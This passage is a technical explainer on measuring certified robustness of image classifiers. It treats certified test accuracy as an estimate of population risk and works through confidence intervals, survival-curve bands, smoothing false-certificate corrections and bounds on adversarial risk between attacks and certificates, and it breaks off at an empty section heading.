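# Certified test accuracy as an estimate of certified risk in the population

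## What certified accuracy measures and what it estimates

Certified accuracy is a score for classifiers that must withstand deliberate tampering with their inputs, most often neural networks that classify images. It is the percentage of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no small change to the input would alter the label. Each proof applies to a single input, so the score describes only the test set, but people mostly use it to estimate the same percentage for new inputs.

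Research on such proofs grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs that look unchanged to a person but that a network gets wrong. In the textbook case, a network that labels a picture "panda" labels it "gibbon" once someone adds a little noise (reproduced in Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023, *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*). Early defences were empirical. Researchers trained a network to resist the known attacks, attacked it, and published the remaining accuracy. Stronger attacks later lowered many of those figures. For example, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, reduced the accuracy of a published defence for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 75% to 0%. Unlike these empirical tests, a proof also covers attacks that no one has invented yet.

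### Robustness at one input

A proof needs a threat model, which states precisely what the attacker may do. The threat model is usually the set of all inputs within some distance ε of the original input x, written $B_\epsilon(x)$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, distance is the largest change to any single pixel. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, it is the Euclidean length of the whole change. For example, an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel across its full range, or a hundred pixels by about a tenth of that range each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

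A classifier f is robust at x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in $B_\epsilon(x)$. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) stated this condition early, in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, and studied the smallest ε at which it fails. The condition does not involve the true label, so a classifier that answers "cat" to every picture is robust everywhere. Certified accuracy therefore requires both a correct prediction and a proof of robustness.

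A certificate is a proof of robustness at one input x, and a certifier is a program that looks for one. The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) illustrates it with a toy network that computes 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If each input lies between −1 and 1, the sum lies between −2 and 2, and the ReLU's output lies between 0 and 2. The final output then also lies between 0 and 2, so it cannot be negative for any input in this range. In a real classifier, the certifier tries to prove that the margin by which the predicted class outscores each rival stays positive.

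Interval bounds are quick to compute but loose. For the expression x − x, with x between −1 and 1, they give a range from −2 to 2, although the answer is always 0. A network can therefore be robust at an input where interval bounds prove nothing. The method is sound, because it never certifies an input that is not robust, but it is not complete. Given enough time, a complete certifier finds either a proof of robustness or an adversarial example for every input. Complete certifiers exist, but the problem is NP-complete (Li, Xie and Li, 2020, *SoK*), and the worst-case running time of the known methods grows exponentially with the size of the network.

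Soundness can fail in practice because the proofs assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, while computers round. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) cites a benchmark that targets such rounding errors, on which 3% of the verification tools' verdicts were wrong.

Randomized smoothing scales to much larger networks by changing the classifier. Cohen and colleagues start from a base network and define a smoothed classifier, which assigns x the class that the base network picks most often over copies of x with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If the base network picks that class with probability at least p > ½, the smoothed classifier's prediction provably stays the same within $\ell_2$ distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ of x, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, a certified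 radius of 0.5 requires p of about 0.977. Nobody can compute this probability exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure uses 100 noisy copies to guess the most likely class and 100,000 more to bound its probability from below. Sampling leaves a small chance α of a false certificate at any given input, which Cohen and colleagues set at 0.001. They reported a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 on 500 ImageNet test images.

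### Clean, adversarial and certified risk

Fix a classifier f, and let (x, y) be a random input and its true label from the population of interest. Clean risk is the probability of an ordinary mistake:

$$R_{\text{clean}} = P[\,f(x) \neq y\,].$$

Adversarial risk is the probability that some allowed perturbation, possibly none at all, produces a mistake:

$$R_{\text{adv}} = P[\,f(x') \neq y \text{ for some } x' \in B_\epsilon(x)\,].$$

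Certified risk also involves a certifier C, with C(x) = 1 if it finds a proof at x and 0 if it does not:

$$R_{\text{cert}} = P[\,f(x) \neq y \text{ or } C(x) = 0\,].$$

Experimenters can also measure the risk that a particular attack finds. If the attack turns x into some point a(x, y) inside $B_\epsilon(x)$, then

$$R_{\text{attack}} = P[\,f(x) \neq y \text{ or } f(a(x,y)) \neq y\,].$$

The corresponding accuracy is one minus the risk in each case. When the certifier is sound, the four risks always stand in the same order:

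$$R_{\text{clean}} \le R_{\text{attack}} \le R_{\text{adv}} \le R_{\text{cert}}.$$

These inequalities hold because each kind of failure includes the one before it. A mistake on the unperturbed input counts as a failure under attack. A successful attack finds an allowed perturbation that f misclassifies, so it counts toward adversarial risk. For the last inequality, if an input does not count toward certified risk, then f(x) = y and a sound certifier has proved that f(x′) = f(x) throughout $B_\epsilon(x)$. So f(x′) = y throughout that set, and the input does not count toward adversarial risk either. With randomized smoothing, each certificate has a chance of up to α of being false, so the last inequality weakens slightly to $R_{\text{adv}} \le R_{\text{cert}} + \alpha$.

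These definitions hold the label y fixed while x moves. If a permitted change turned a handwritten 3 into an 8, a classifier that correctly answered 8 would be counted as wrong. Mangal and colleagues rule this out by assuming that inputs with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart and that the true label never changes within ε of an input. Under these assumptions, they prove that no attacker confined to $B_\epsilon(x)$ can push accuracy below $1 - R_{\text{cert}}$. The assumptions are easy to accept for small ε but harder to accept as ε grows.

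The test-set versions replace each probability with a fraction of the n test pairs. The ordering holds for each pair, so it holds on every test set, even a badly chosen one. It may not hold between a sample and the population, because a lucky test set can give a certified error below the population's adversarial risk.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, computed every term for a small network that classifies MNIST handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The network misclassified 1.89% of the unaltered test images. A standard gradient-based attack raised the error to 4.11%. Their complete certifier gave a definite answer for every image, so they could calculate the exact adversarial error, which was 4.38%. An earlier incomplete certifier had shown only that it was at most 5.82%.

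The ordering can also be used to check the software. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports higher accuracy under attack than certified accuracy at every perturbation size, as must be the case if the certificates are right. This is a fairly weak test, since the two percentages can be in the correct order even when a few certificates are false. It is stricter to attack each certified input and look for even one success.

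### Ten inputs

Suppose a test set has ten inputs. The classifier gets one of them wrong. An attack succeeds on two more, the certifier proves robustness at five, and the last two are undecided, meaning that the attack failed and the certifier could not prove robustness. In the table, 1 marks an error.

| Input | Outcome | Clean error | Error under attack | Adversarial error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
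| 1 | certified | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | broken by an attack | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | certified | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | undecided | 0 | 0 | ? | 1 |
| 5 | certified | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | misclassified | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | certified | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | broken by an attack | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | undecided | 0 | 0 | ? | 1 |
| 10 | certified | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | 3 | 3 to 5 | 5 |

Clean accuracy is 90%, empirical robust accuracy (the share that survives the attacks) is 70%, and certified accuracy is 50%. The true robust accuracy on these ten inputs is from 50% to 70%, and it is not known exactly only because two inputs are undecided. Input 6 may well have a certificate proving that the classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout $B_\epsilon(x)$, but that would not change any column.

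Suppose someone now reruns a complete certifier overnight, and it finds an adversarial example near input 4 and a proof for input 9. The adversarial error turns out to be exactly 4 in 10, and the certified error drops from 5 in 10 to 4 in 10 even though the network has not changed.

### The certifier is part of the figure

Adversarial risk depends on the classifier, the threat model and the population. Certified risk also depends on the certifier (the C in its definition) and its time limit. The MNIST network above had a certified error of 5.82% with one certifier and 4.38% with another. Tjeng and colleagues point out that even a complete certifier acts as an incomplete one under a time limit, because it resolves only some cases within the limit.

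Specialists' definitions take the certifier's limited computing budget into account. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe an annual competition for verification tools in which each problem consists of a network, a property to prove and a timeout. A tool that runs out of time scores zero, the same as one that crashes. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) define certified accuracy in terms of complete verification, but note that hard cases often stay unsolved within a reasonable computing budget. For randomized smoothing, the budget is the number of noisy copies the certifier draws, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) derives how far certified accuracy drops, on average, when that number is reduced.

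Mao and colleagues report an extreme case on MNIST at ε = 0.1. A network trained against attacks kept 98.97% accuracy under attack, but its certified accuracy is listed as roughly zero. A network trained with interval bounds kept 98.27% accuracy under attack and had a certified accuracy of 98.26%. The near-zero figure is based on ten images, none of which the certifier could certify within 1,000 seconds each. The certifier's failure to prove robustness in that time does not mean the attack-trained network is easy to fool, and that network may even be the more robust of the two.

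A larger test set reduces sampling error but does not change bias. On a random test set, the measured clean error is an unbiased estimate of clean error in the population. The error under attack, as Uesato and colleagues stress, is biased downwards as a measure of adversarial risk, because attacks fail to find some adversarial examples. Certified error is biased upwards because certification methods fail to certify some inputs on which the model is robust.

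### From one certificate to a forecast

People tend to conflate three claims in papers and in discussions of those papers: "this input is certified", "49% of these test inputs are certified" and "49% of future inputs will be certifiable".

"This input is certified" is a theorem about one input x or, with smoothing, the output of a procedure that errs with probability at most 0.001. It does not depend on any population or on how the input was chosen, so it would be just as true of an image picked by hand for being easy. It does not show anything about the next image or whether the label is right.

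"49% of these test inputs are certified" is a count, about 245 of 500 images in the ImageNet experiment, and it is as reliable as the individual proofs. At α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates among 500 images is at most one half. The wording is slightly imprecise because the 49% excludes images certified for a wrong label.

The claim that 49% of future inputs will be certifiable is a forecast, and proofs about the 500 images cannot establish it alone. Mangal and colleagues complain that the literature often leaves this wider guarantee unspecified. They define the test-set share and the population share separately, and note that only the test-set share can be measured. Let Z be 1 for a test pair that the classifier gets right and the certifier certifies, and 0 otherwise. Certified accuracy is the average of Z over the test set. If the pairs are independent draws from the population,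 and nobody used them to choose the classifier, the certifier or its settings, then each Z has mean $1 - R_{\text{cert}}$, and so does certified accuracy. It "estimates" the population figure in the sense that its average over the test sets one might have drawn equals that figure.

The conditions for estimating certified risk from certified test accuracy are easy to break. Certification is slow, so researchers often run it on only part of a test set. Le and Cao, for instance, use the first 100 test images, which could give a misleading estimate if the file is not in random order. A researcher who tries twenty classifiers on the same images and reports the best score will, on average, report too high a number. Future inputs must also come from the same population as the test set, which no certifier can check.

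The forecast also assumes that the same certifier will run with the same amount of computation. Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on their hardware. A system that must answer within a second could not run that procedure on the same machine, so the 49% figure would not apply to it. The share of future inputs that will receive any certificate can only be higher than 49%, because it also includes inputs with a certified wrong answer. Without labels, users cannot tell which certified answers are correct.

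Even when every condition is met, an estimate from 500 images can differ from the population figure by several percentage points in either direction. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) accounts for this uncertainty explicitly, though for random rather than worst-case perturbations. It requires the m examples to be drawn independently and, if s of them have certificates, subtracts a margin for sampling error from s/m before stating any guarantee for the population.

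## Confidence intervals for a reported certified accuracy

Cohen and colleagues certified about 245 of 500 ImageNet images and reported a certified accuracy of 49%. Another 500 images from the same population would probably have given a different count, and the binomial distribution describes how much the count is likely to vary.

### Why the count is binomial

Let p be the certified accuracy in the population, which is $1 - R_{\text{cert}}$, and let S be the number of test inputs that the classifier gets right and the certifier certifies. Suppose researchers fix the classifier, the certifier and all the settings, and only then draw n inputs independently from the population. Each input adds one to S with probability p, so

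$$P[S = s] = \binom{n}{s}\, p^s (1-p)^{n-s}.$$

*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) treats ordinary test errors on independent examples as tosses of a biased coin, where the bias is the classifier's true error rate. The same reasoning applies to certified accuracy, however the certifier works, because each example is either both correct and certified or it is not.

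The comparison with a single coin holds even though some images are far easier to certify than others, because the images are drawn at random. Before the draw, the tenth image is as likely to be an easy one as the first, so both have the same chance p of success. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, likewise treats the questions in a language model test as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of questions.

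The order of events does matter. Langford describes a game in which a learner must commit to a classifier before a verifier draws the test examples. If researchers instead report the best of several classifiers, S is the largest of several counts and no longer binomial.

Independence is harder to ensure. Langford calls it the only assumption in the theory that nobody can verify. Miller shows that the usual standard error can be too small when test items come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. On one popular reading test, the standard error that accounts for the grouping was more than three times the usual one. Image collections can have the same problem if they contain several frames from one video. In an extreme case, if 500 images came in 100 groups of five and all five images in a group always had the same outcome, the sample would hold only 100 independent observations.

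When the assumptions hold, the measured certified accuracy S/n has standard deviation

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which statisticians call its standard error. It is largest at p = ½, where it equals 2.2 percentage points for 500 images and 0.5 points for 10,000. Four times as many images halve it.

### Four intervals

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the sample by a rule whose intervals would contain p in at least 95% of repeated samples. The 95% describes the rule, because the particular interval computed from 245 successes out of 500 either contains p or does not.

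Write $\hat p$ for S/n and z for 1.96, the number of standard deviations either side of the mean that covers 95% of a normal distribution. The best-known rule, the normal interval, replaces the unknown p in the standard error with $\hat p$:

$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

Wilson's interval also uses the normal approximation, but it keeps the unknown p in the standard error. It contains every p for which $\hat p$ lies within z standard errors of p. Solving that quadratic inequality gives

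$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution itself. Its lower limit is the value $p_L$ at which a count of S or more would have probability 2.5%, and its upper limit is the value $p_U$ at which a count of S or fewer would have probability 2.5%:

$$P[\text{Bin}(n, p_L) \ge S] = 0.025, \qquad P[\text{Bin}(n, p_U) \le S] = 0.025.$$

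The lower limit is 0 if S = 0, and the upper limit is 1 if S = n. Langford's test-set bound is one side of this interval, applied to the number of errors.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest formula. For a 1 − δ interval it is

$$\hat p \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The width depends only on n and δ. The table gives the 95% intervals from all four rules, with negative limits set to zero. The CIFAR-10 figure is an invented but realistic result on the full test set of 10,000 images.

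| Certified inputs | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 245 of 500 ImageNet images (49%) | 44.6–53.4% | 44.6–53.4% | 44.5–53.5% | 42.9–55.1% |
| 3,540 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images (35.4%) | 34.5–36.3% | 34.5–36.3% | 34.5–36.3% | 34.0–36.8% |
| 50 of 100 images (50%) | 40.2–59.8% | 40.4–59.6% | 39.8–60.2% | 36.4–63.6% |
| 0 of 10 images (0%) | 0–0% | 0–27.8% | 0–30.8% | 0–42.9% |

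In the first three rows, the choice among normal, Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals makes little difference. The margin is about 4.4 points for the ImageNet result, 0.9 points for the CIFAR-10 result and 10 points for 100 images. Certified accuracies of 49% and 46% on 500 images each are therefore not enough to conclude that the first classifier is better, although a proper comparison accounts for both classifiers being tested on the same images.

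The normal interval fails in the last row because the certifier succeeds on no inputs, which makes the estimated standard error zero and gives the interval zero width. Mao and colleagues' near-zero figure for the attack-trained MNIST network is a result of this kind. Even if their ten images were drawn at random, the certifier might succeed on up to 31% of images in the population. The normal interval also fails when a certifier succeeds on 98 of 100 inputs. It runs from 95.3% to an impossible 100.7%, while Wilson's runs from 93.0% to 99.4%.

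Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, drew true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated many small test sets for each, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 test items, nominal 95% normal intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Most of the shortfall comes from accuracies near 0 or 1. At a true accuracy of 50% and n = 100, coverage is 94.3% by the binomial formula, close to the nominal 95%. At a true accuracy of 1%, the sample has no successes 37% of the time, and the interval then contains only zero and misses the true accuracy.

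Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval, or a Bayesian one that starts by treating every value of p as equally likely. For 245 successes out of 500, the Bayesian interval is also 44.6% to 53.4%. They decline to name a sample size above which the normal interval is safe, because that depends on p, and they note that the better intervals take no more work. Standard statistical software includes both the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals. Miller instead recommends the normal approximation for tests with many questions, and asks authors to report the number of questions and the standard error beside every score. For mid-range certified accuracies on 500 or more images, the two recommendations give nearly the same error bars.

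Wilson's interval is an approximation, and its coverage can fall below the stated level for nearly perfect classifiers. Suppose the true certified accuracy is 99.83% and the test set has 100 inputs. The interval contains the true value only if all 100 inputs succeed, which happens 84% of the time. The Clopper-Pearson interval's coverage never falls below the stated level, so it is the better choice when coverage must be guaranteed or when the score is close to 0% or 100%.

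That guarantee requires some extra width. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, explains that the interval has to be too wide for most values of p because a sample of n inputs has only n + 1 possible counts. The rule can therefore produce only n + 1 different intervals, and these cannot give exactly 95% coverage at every p between 0 and 1. Voráček removes the excess width by adding a random number to the calculation, which makes the coverage exact. This would improve the ImageNet interval little, since the Clopper-Pearson interval extends only about a tenth of a point further on each side than Wilson's.

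Hoeffding's interval is also always valid, but it is wider than necessary because it allows for the largest variance a score between 0 and 1 can have. Langford compares it with the exact binomial interval for a classifier that errs on 38 of 100 examples. At the 90% level, Hoeffding's interval for the true error runs from 26% to 50%, and the exact one from 30% to 47%. The gap grows as the accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST network had a certified accuracy of 95.62% with the complete certifier. On 10,000 images, the margin from the normal approximation is 0.4 percentage points and Hoeffding's is 1.4. Hoeffding's formula is most useful in proofs, for quick planning, and for scores that are not just 0 or 1.

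People who rely on a classifier often care only about the lower limit on its certified accuracy in the population, and can then put the whole 5% chance of error on that side. For the ImageNet result, the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson lower limit is 45.2%, compared with 44.5% for the two-sided interval. Researchers must choose the one-sided form before they see the result.

### Why the samples are small

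Cohen and colleagues needed about 15 hours to certify 500 ImageNet images at 110 seconds each. Certifying all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, which they used for testing, would take about 1,500 hours, or nine weeks on one machine, and would cut the margin of error from 4.4 percentage points to 0.44. They certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 15 seconds each, which comes to about 42 hours.

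The 500 ImageNet images are every 100th image in the validation set. This is systematic sampling, not random sampling, so the binomial formula applies only by analogy. The analogy is good if the order of the file is unrelated to how hard the images are. It is less clear if the file is sorted by class. The validation set has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, so every 100th image would come from every second class. The sample would be spread evenly over 500 classes, which tends to reduce the error, but it would omit the other 500. Drawing 500 images with a random number generator is no harder and removes the doubt about whether the formula applies, at least for the step from the sample to the full validation set.

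*CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021) studies robustness to random rotations, shifts and changes of brightness, and uses 500 test images in each experiment, citing Cohen and colleagues for that number. The images were chosen at random from MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the number 500 has no special statistical merit. At a certified accuracy near 50%, a margin of error of 2 percentage points requires about 2,400 images, and a margin of 5 points requires about 385.

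Another way to get a larger sample is to speed up the certifier, most simply by using fewer noisy copies of each image. With 10,000 copies instead of 100,000, the same 15 hours would cover about 5,000 images, and the margin would fall to 1.4 points. However, a certifier that uses fewer copies tends to certify smaller radii. At σ = 0.25, the largest radius it can certify, reached when every noisy copy of an image gets the same answer, falls from about 0.95 to about 0.80.

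After only ten noisy copies of an image, it may already be clear that the certifier will not succeed, and the remaining 99,990 are then wasted. Stopping early based on the results would normally invalidate an ordinary confidence interval. Voráček therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid simultaneously for every number of copies. The certifier can then stop as soon as the answer is clear, and the chance of a false certificate stays at or below α. Researchers could use the time saved to test more images.

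### The whole curve at once

Papers usually plot certified accuracy against the radius, and readers look at the whole curve. A 95% interval at each radius does not give 95% confidence that the intervals contain the true value at every radius, because any one of them could miss.

The curve has a simple statistical form. Let $R_i$ be the certified radius of the ith test input, and set it to −1 if the classifier is wrong or the certifier fails. The certified accuracy at radius r is the share of inputs that have a certified radius of at least r:

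$$\hat G(r) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : R_i \ge r\}.$$

Certified accuracy as a function of the radius r is an empirical survival function. It gives the share of inputs whose certificates still hold at radius r, just as a survival function in medicine gives the share of patients still alive after r years. It cannot rise as r grows. Some certifiers run separately at each radius with a time limit, and may time out at a small radius after succeeding at a larger one. The proof at the larger radius also covers the smaller one, so the input counts as certified at both.

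Let G(r) be the same curve for the population. Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1956 that the largest gap between two such curves is unlikely to be big, and Pascal Massart found the best constant in 1990. For n independent inputs,

$$P\left[\sup_r |\hat G(r) - G(r)| > t\right] \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

The bound does not depend on the shape of the curve. If the distribution of radii is continuous, replacing each radius with its rank in the population turns the radii into uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 without changing the largest gap, so one calculation for uniform numbers covers every continuous distribution. Ties, such as the many inputs with $R_i = -1$, can only make the largest gap smaller.

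To get a band with confidence 1 − δ, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for t:

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Moving the measured curve up and down by t gives a band that contains the entire population curve in at least 95% of samples. At this confidence level, t is 6.1 points for 500 inputs and 1.4 points for 10,000. Hoeffding's interval for a single radius uses the same formula, so anyone who already uses it can cover the whole curve without widening the interval. For 500 inputs and a certified accuracy of 49%, the band extends about 1.7 points further on each side than the normal interval.

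The next table applies the band to the ImageNet classifier that Cohen and colleagues smoothed with σ = 1.00, again on 500 images.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Wilson interval at this radius alone | Band for the whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 39.7–48.4% | 37.9–50.1% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 33.9–42.3% | 31.9–44.1% |
| 1.0 | 33% | 29.0–37.2% | 26.9–39.1% |
| 1.5 | 26% | 22.3–30.0% | 19.9–32.1% |
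| 2.0 | 19% | 15.8–22.7% | 12.9–25.1% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 9.4–15.1% | 5.9–18.1% |

With the band, a reader can choose a radius after seeing the plot, and can also bound the radius at which the population's certified accuracy drops below a given level, such as 30%. The band is entirely above 30% at radius 0.5 and entirely below it at radius 2.0, so the crossing point lies between those radii. The measured curve crosses 30% between 1.0 and 1.5, but with 500 images the data locate the population's crossing point only roughly.

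The band has the same width everywhere, so it is loose where the certified accuracy is low. If the radii are few and chosen in advance, dividing the 5% among them gives narrower intervals there. With seven radii, each interval needs about 99.3% confidence, which raises z from 1.96 to 2.69. The normal margin is then 6.0 points at an accuracy of 49%, about the same as the band, but only 3.9 points at 12%.

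A band of this kind covers one classifier. Cohen and colleagues' headline results use the best noise level at each radius, so they combine several classifiers' curves. Choosing the noise level on the same 500 images used to measure accuracy adds a bias that the band for a single curve does not include.

### False certificates from smoothing

With randomized smoothing, certified accuracy depends on two random samples, the images that researchers draw and the noisy copies that the certifier draws for each image. Cohen and colleagues use a one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit for the noisy copies. Those draws are independent because the computer generates the noise.

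Since each certificate has a chance of up to α of being false, the number of reported certificates may exceed the number of images on which the smoothed classifier is really correct and robust. An appendix to their paper corrects for this. If a share Y/m of the m test images received a certificate and the right label, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the true share of those m images is at least

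$$\frac{Y/m - \alpha - w}{1-\alpha}, \qquad\text{where}\quad w = \sqrt{2\alpha(1-\alpha)L/m} + \frac{L}{3m} \quad\text{and}\quad L = \ln(1/\rho).$$

With Y/m = 49%, m = 500 and both α and ρ equal to 0.001, the bound is 48.0%. Cohen and colleagues plotted the corrected and uncorrected curves, found that they almost overlapped, and reported the uncorrected figures. The only randomness in this bound is the certifier's noise, so it holds for these 500 images, however they were chosen, and does not extend to other images.

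A bound for the population is simpler. Let q be the probability that a fresh input gets the right label and a certificate at radius r, counting both the draw of the input and the certifier's noise. Let A be the probability that the smoothed classifier is really correct and robust on a fresh input, which is $1 - R_{\text{adv}}$. An input of this kind receives a certificate with probability at most 1, and any other input receives a certificate with the right label with probability at most α. Therefore

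$$q \le A + (1 - A)\alpha, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad A \ge \frac{q - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}.$$

The difference between q and this lower bound is α(1 − q)/(1 − α). At α = 0.001, it is less than 0.1 percentage points for any q above 0.1%, and about 0.05 percentage points when q is 49%.

The reported certified accuracy estimates q. If the certifier draws fresh noise for each image, the reported successes are independent and each has probability q, so their number is binomial. The intervals above therefore apply to q unchanged and already include the effect of the certifier's noise. For the ImageNet result, the lower Clopper-Pearson limit for q is 44.5%, and the correction for false certificates does not change it at that precision. False certificates contribute a twentieth of a point of uncertainty, compared with over four points from the choice of images.

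The calculation relies on fresh noise for each input, which is not possible in some newer uses of smoothing. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, certify classifiers against attackers who tamper with the training data. They add the noise to the training set, so they have to train another model for each noisy copy. They train 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and also set α = 0.001. Training new models for every test input would take far too much computation, so they use the votes of the same models for all of them.

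An unlucky collection of models could therefore produce false certificates on many inputs. The average rate of false certificates over all possible collections is still at most α, but the rate for the collection that researchers trained may be higher. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can exceed a multiple of its average, shows that this rate is below 20α with probability at least 95%. At α = 0.001, that means fewer than 2% of fresh inputs receive false certificates, with the same probability. The real rate is probably much lower, but researchers who want a guarantee for the population would have to subtract up to two percentage points instead of 0.1, or use a smaller α.

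## Bounding true adversarial risk between attacks and certificates

Certified risk is an upper bound on adversarial risk, and successful attacks on the same network give a lower bound. On a test set, the gap between the two bounds is the share of inputs where the attacks find no error but the certificate can't rule one out.

### Three counts

On a test set of n inputs, let A be the number that the network misclassifies with or without an attack, and let B be the number that are misclassified or not certified. Let T be the number of adversarial errors, which is usually unknown. If the certifier is sound, then A ≤ T ≤ B on every test set, and B − A is the number of undecided inputs.

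In their study of certified training, Kaulen and colleagues retrained several CIFAR-10 networks with published settings to check their own software, and measured both accuracy under attack and certified accuracy at ε = 2/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. They trained one network with MTL-IBP, which minimises a weighted average of the loss on attacked images and a worst-case loss computed from interval bounds. They certified it with CROWN, a fast, incomplete certifier that bounds the network's output above and below by linear functions of the input. The network classified 80.04% of the images correctly without an attack and 68.76% under attack, and CROWN certified 50.09%. On 10,000 test images, these percentages correspond to the following counts.

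| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Misclassified without any perturbation | 1,996 |
| Broken by the attack | 1,128 |
| Undecided | 1,867 |
| Correct and certified | 5,009 |

A is therefore 3,124 and B is 4,991, so the adversarial error on these images is between 31.24% and 49.91%.

There is no particular reason to treat the midpoint of this range, about 41%, as the best estimate. The undecided images are not a random sample of the test set. Tjeng and colleagues found that a standard attack was far more likely to miss when the nearest adversarial example was almost ε away from the image. Loose bounds also tend to fail to certify images that are only narrowly robust. The share of settled images that were robust is therefore weak evidence about the undecided ones.

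### A confidence interval for the true risk

If the test images are independent draws and nobody used them to choose the network, T is binomial with success probability $R_{\text{adv}}$. With T known, the Clopper-Pearson rule would give a lower limit L(T) and an upper limit U(T) for the risk. Both limits rise with the count. Since A ≤ T ≤ B, the interval from L(A) to U(B) contains the interval from L(T) to U(T), so

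$$P[\,L(A) \le R_{\text{adv}} \le U(B)\,] \;\ge\; P[\,L(T) \le R_{\text{adv}} \le U(T)\,] \;\ge\; 0.95.$$

For the retrained MTL-IBP network, the interval runs from 30.3% to 50.9%. Sampling error adds 0.9 percentage points at the lower end and 1.0 at the upper end.

This argument holds however researchers find their attacks and certificates. They may try a dozen attacks and keep whichever works on each image, or rerun the certifier with a longer time limit on the remaining images. Such tuning could make A/n a poor estimate of how often one particular attack succeeds in the population, but A still cannot exceed T. Researchers need to fix only the network and the threat model before they see the images. Tuning the network on the test set, which is common in certified training, would tend to make both ends of the interval too low.

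Each Clopper-Pearson limit has at most a 2.5% chance of error, so the chance that either is wrong is at most 5%, even though A and B come from the same images. Someone who needs only an upper bound on the risk can use a one-sided limit, which is 50.7% here instead of 50.9%. When both ends matter, an equal split is a sensible default, because the two standard errors are 0.46 and 0.50 points and an unequal split would hardly shorten the interval.

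Econometricians would call the adversarial risk partially identified. With a fixed attack and a fixed certifier, even unlimited test images would narrow it down only to the range from $R_{\text{attack}}$ to $R_{\text{cert}}$. In *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (2004), Guido Imbens and Charles Manski pointed out that a confidence interval for such a quantity can be shorter if it has to contain only the true value and not the whole range.

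In the MTL-IBP example the two ends are almost 19 points apart, so the true risk cannot be close to both. If it is at the lower end, the upper limit could miss it only through an error of about 37 standard errors. In practice only the lower limit can then fail, so it can use the whole 5%. The same reasoning applies at the upper end. Each margin is then 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96. If the gap were zero, however, both limits could fail, and intervals with the smaller margin would contain the true risk only 90% of the time. Imbens and Manski therefore choose a multiplier c between these two values by solving

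$$\Phi\!\left(c + \frac{\Delta}{s}\right) - \Phi(-c) = 0.95,$$

where Δ is the measured gap, s is the larger of the two standard errors and Φ is the normal distribution function. The table compares the two rules on the MTL-IBP network and on two networks from Tjeng and colleagues.

| Network | Range on the test set | 2.5% at each end | Imbens–Manski interval | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP, CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 31.24–49.91% | 30.3–50.9% | 30.5–50.7% | 1.645 |
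| Tjeng and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 49.84–50.20% | 48.9–51.2% | 49.0–51.1% | 1.72 |
| Tjeng and colleagues, MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 4.38% exactly | 4.0–4.8% | 4.0–4.8% | 1.96 |

For test sets of this size, the equal split is the better choice. The shorter interval moves each end inward by less than 0.2 points and, unlike the equal split, requires researchers to fix the attack and the certifier in advance.

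### More images or more computation

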